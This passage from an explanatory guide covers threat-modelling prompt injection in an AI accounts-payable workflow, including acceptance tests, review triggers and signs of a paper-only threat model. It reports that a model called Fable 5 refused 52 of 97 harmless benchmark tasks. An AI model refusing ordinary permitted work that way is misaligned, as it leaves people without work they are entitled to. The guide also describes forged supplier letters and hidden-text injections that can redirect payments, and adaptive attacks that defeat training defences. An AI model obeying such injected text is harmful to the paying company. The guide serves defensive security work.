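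However, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score as proof of general immunity, since adaptive attacks might still succeed. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers bypassed a combination of two training methods every time, and 12 other defences with similar ease. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so filters may also have no suspicious phrase to detect.

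Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks gets a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. That judgement is too harsh for mass-mailed fraud, and few checks in an accounts department catch 99%, but it is fair when the detector faces a supplier who can keep revising an invoice.

Filters and training combine well with architecture because they lower the chance that an attack misleads the model, while architecture limits the damage if it does. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of misleading the model and costs $5,000 if it does, for an expected loss of $500. Training that cuts the chance to 1% reduces the expected loss to $50, as does a design that limits the damage to $500. Using both reduces it to $5. The design still limits the damage to $500 if the 1% estimate is wrong.

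For payments, architectural limits should come first, because the steps are predictable and the company has records to check against. A research assistant that reads the open web has neither advantage, so it will have to depend more on its model's training. In the redesigned invoice workflow, a well-trained model still reads more invoices correctly, and an intake filter can quarantine a file with hidden text before it wastes the clerk's time, but neither justifies skipping a later check.

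### Acceptance tests

Someone who didn't write the threat model should review it. These five tests can expose most gaps, and a reviewer can apply them without being a security specialist.

| Requirement | What the reviewer asks to see | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every source has a named writer | The people or groups who can write to it, according to the system's current permissions | "It's internal" |
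| Every sink has a check outside the model | The code or person that checks, and the independent record they use | "The system prompt forbids it" |
| Every path has an owner | A named person who has the authority to change the control | "The security team" |
| Every path has a test | The date, software version and result of the last run | A result from before the last update |
| Every path has a recorded residual risk | What could still go wrong, a plausible loss, and who accepted it | "Low" |

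An entry for the forged letter could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Path | A forged letter redirects Marlow's payment |
| Owner | The accounts manager |
| Check | Code pays only the confirmed account in the supplier record |
| Test | Every quarter, a tester emails a letter with a test account number from outside and then submits a matching invoice |
| Last result | 12 November: the payment went to the confirmed account |
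| Residual risk | An employee changes the record without phoning; $8,400 lost if Marlow notices after two invoices |
| Accepted by | The finance director |

To look for missing paths, the reviewer can pair every source with every sink. The original map had six sources and four sinks (the payment system, the database, the clerk's screen and the clerk's outgoing email), which makes 24 pairs. Each pair needs either an attack path or a sentence explaining why there isn't one. For example, the system prompt can affect payments, so the threat model should include a developer with a grudge.

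This method can't find a source that is missing from the map. The reviewer should therefore also check the map against logs of what the software read when it processed a few recent invoices. If the logs show a shared folder that the map doesn't include, the threat model is incomplete, however good its entries are. Even a model that passes all these tests may omit an attack that nobody has thought of, so "complete" can only mean that it covers every known route and that people keep looking for others.

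### Changes that call for a new review

A review applies to the system as it was on that day. Some later changes look too small to need another one.

| Change | What it could break | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new connector | Outsiders gain a way in, or data gains a way out | The source list, its labels and every pair that involves the connector |
| A new model | Resistance to injection, reading accuracy or willingness to do the work | The marked test documents and a batch of ordinary invoices |
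| A new prompt | How the model fills in the fields | The same tests as for a new model |
| A new parser | Which text reaches the model | The tests for hidden text, missing text and altered numbers |
| A higher approval limit | The size of the largest automatic loss | The loss estimates, the monthly ceilings and the owner's acceptance of the risk |

Connectors need particular care in a framework like Microsoft's, which treats a tool without a label as trusted. If a developer connected a supplier portal and forgot the label, the system would trust every supplier's text as much as a company record and would report no error.

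A more secure model can also be worse at the job. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, perhaps because the setting resembled an attack. If a new model refused even 5% of invoices, the clerk would have 150 more invoices to handle each month.

A single edit to a settings file can raise the approval limit from $5,000 to $10,000, which doubles the largest automatic payment and removes the clerk's review of every invoice between the two amounts. Vendors can change a hosted service without telling anyone, so a company that uses one should ask for notice of new versions and run a small set of test invoices every week.

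### Signs of a threat model that exists only on paper

Some threat models satisfy an auditor without changing the system. A reviewer can check for this by asking what the team did differently because of the threat model. If nobody can name a permission the team removed, a limit it lowered or a feature it dropped, the team may have written the threat model after making all its decisions.

A threat model often contains signs that it may be incomplete. Its diagram may show the system as it was at launch and omit connectors added since. Most of its controls may be instructions in the system prompt. Every risk may have the same rating, and every test may have passed the first time, which usually means the tests were too easy. Some of the named owners may have left the company or may not know they were named.

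The reviewer should also talk to the people who do the work. For example, the threat model may require a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank account. If the clerk says an email from a familiar address is usually enough, the reviewer should record that as the actual control and reassess the risk.
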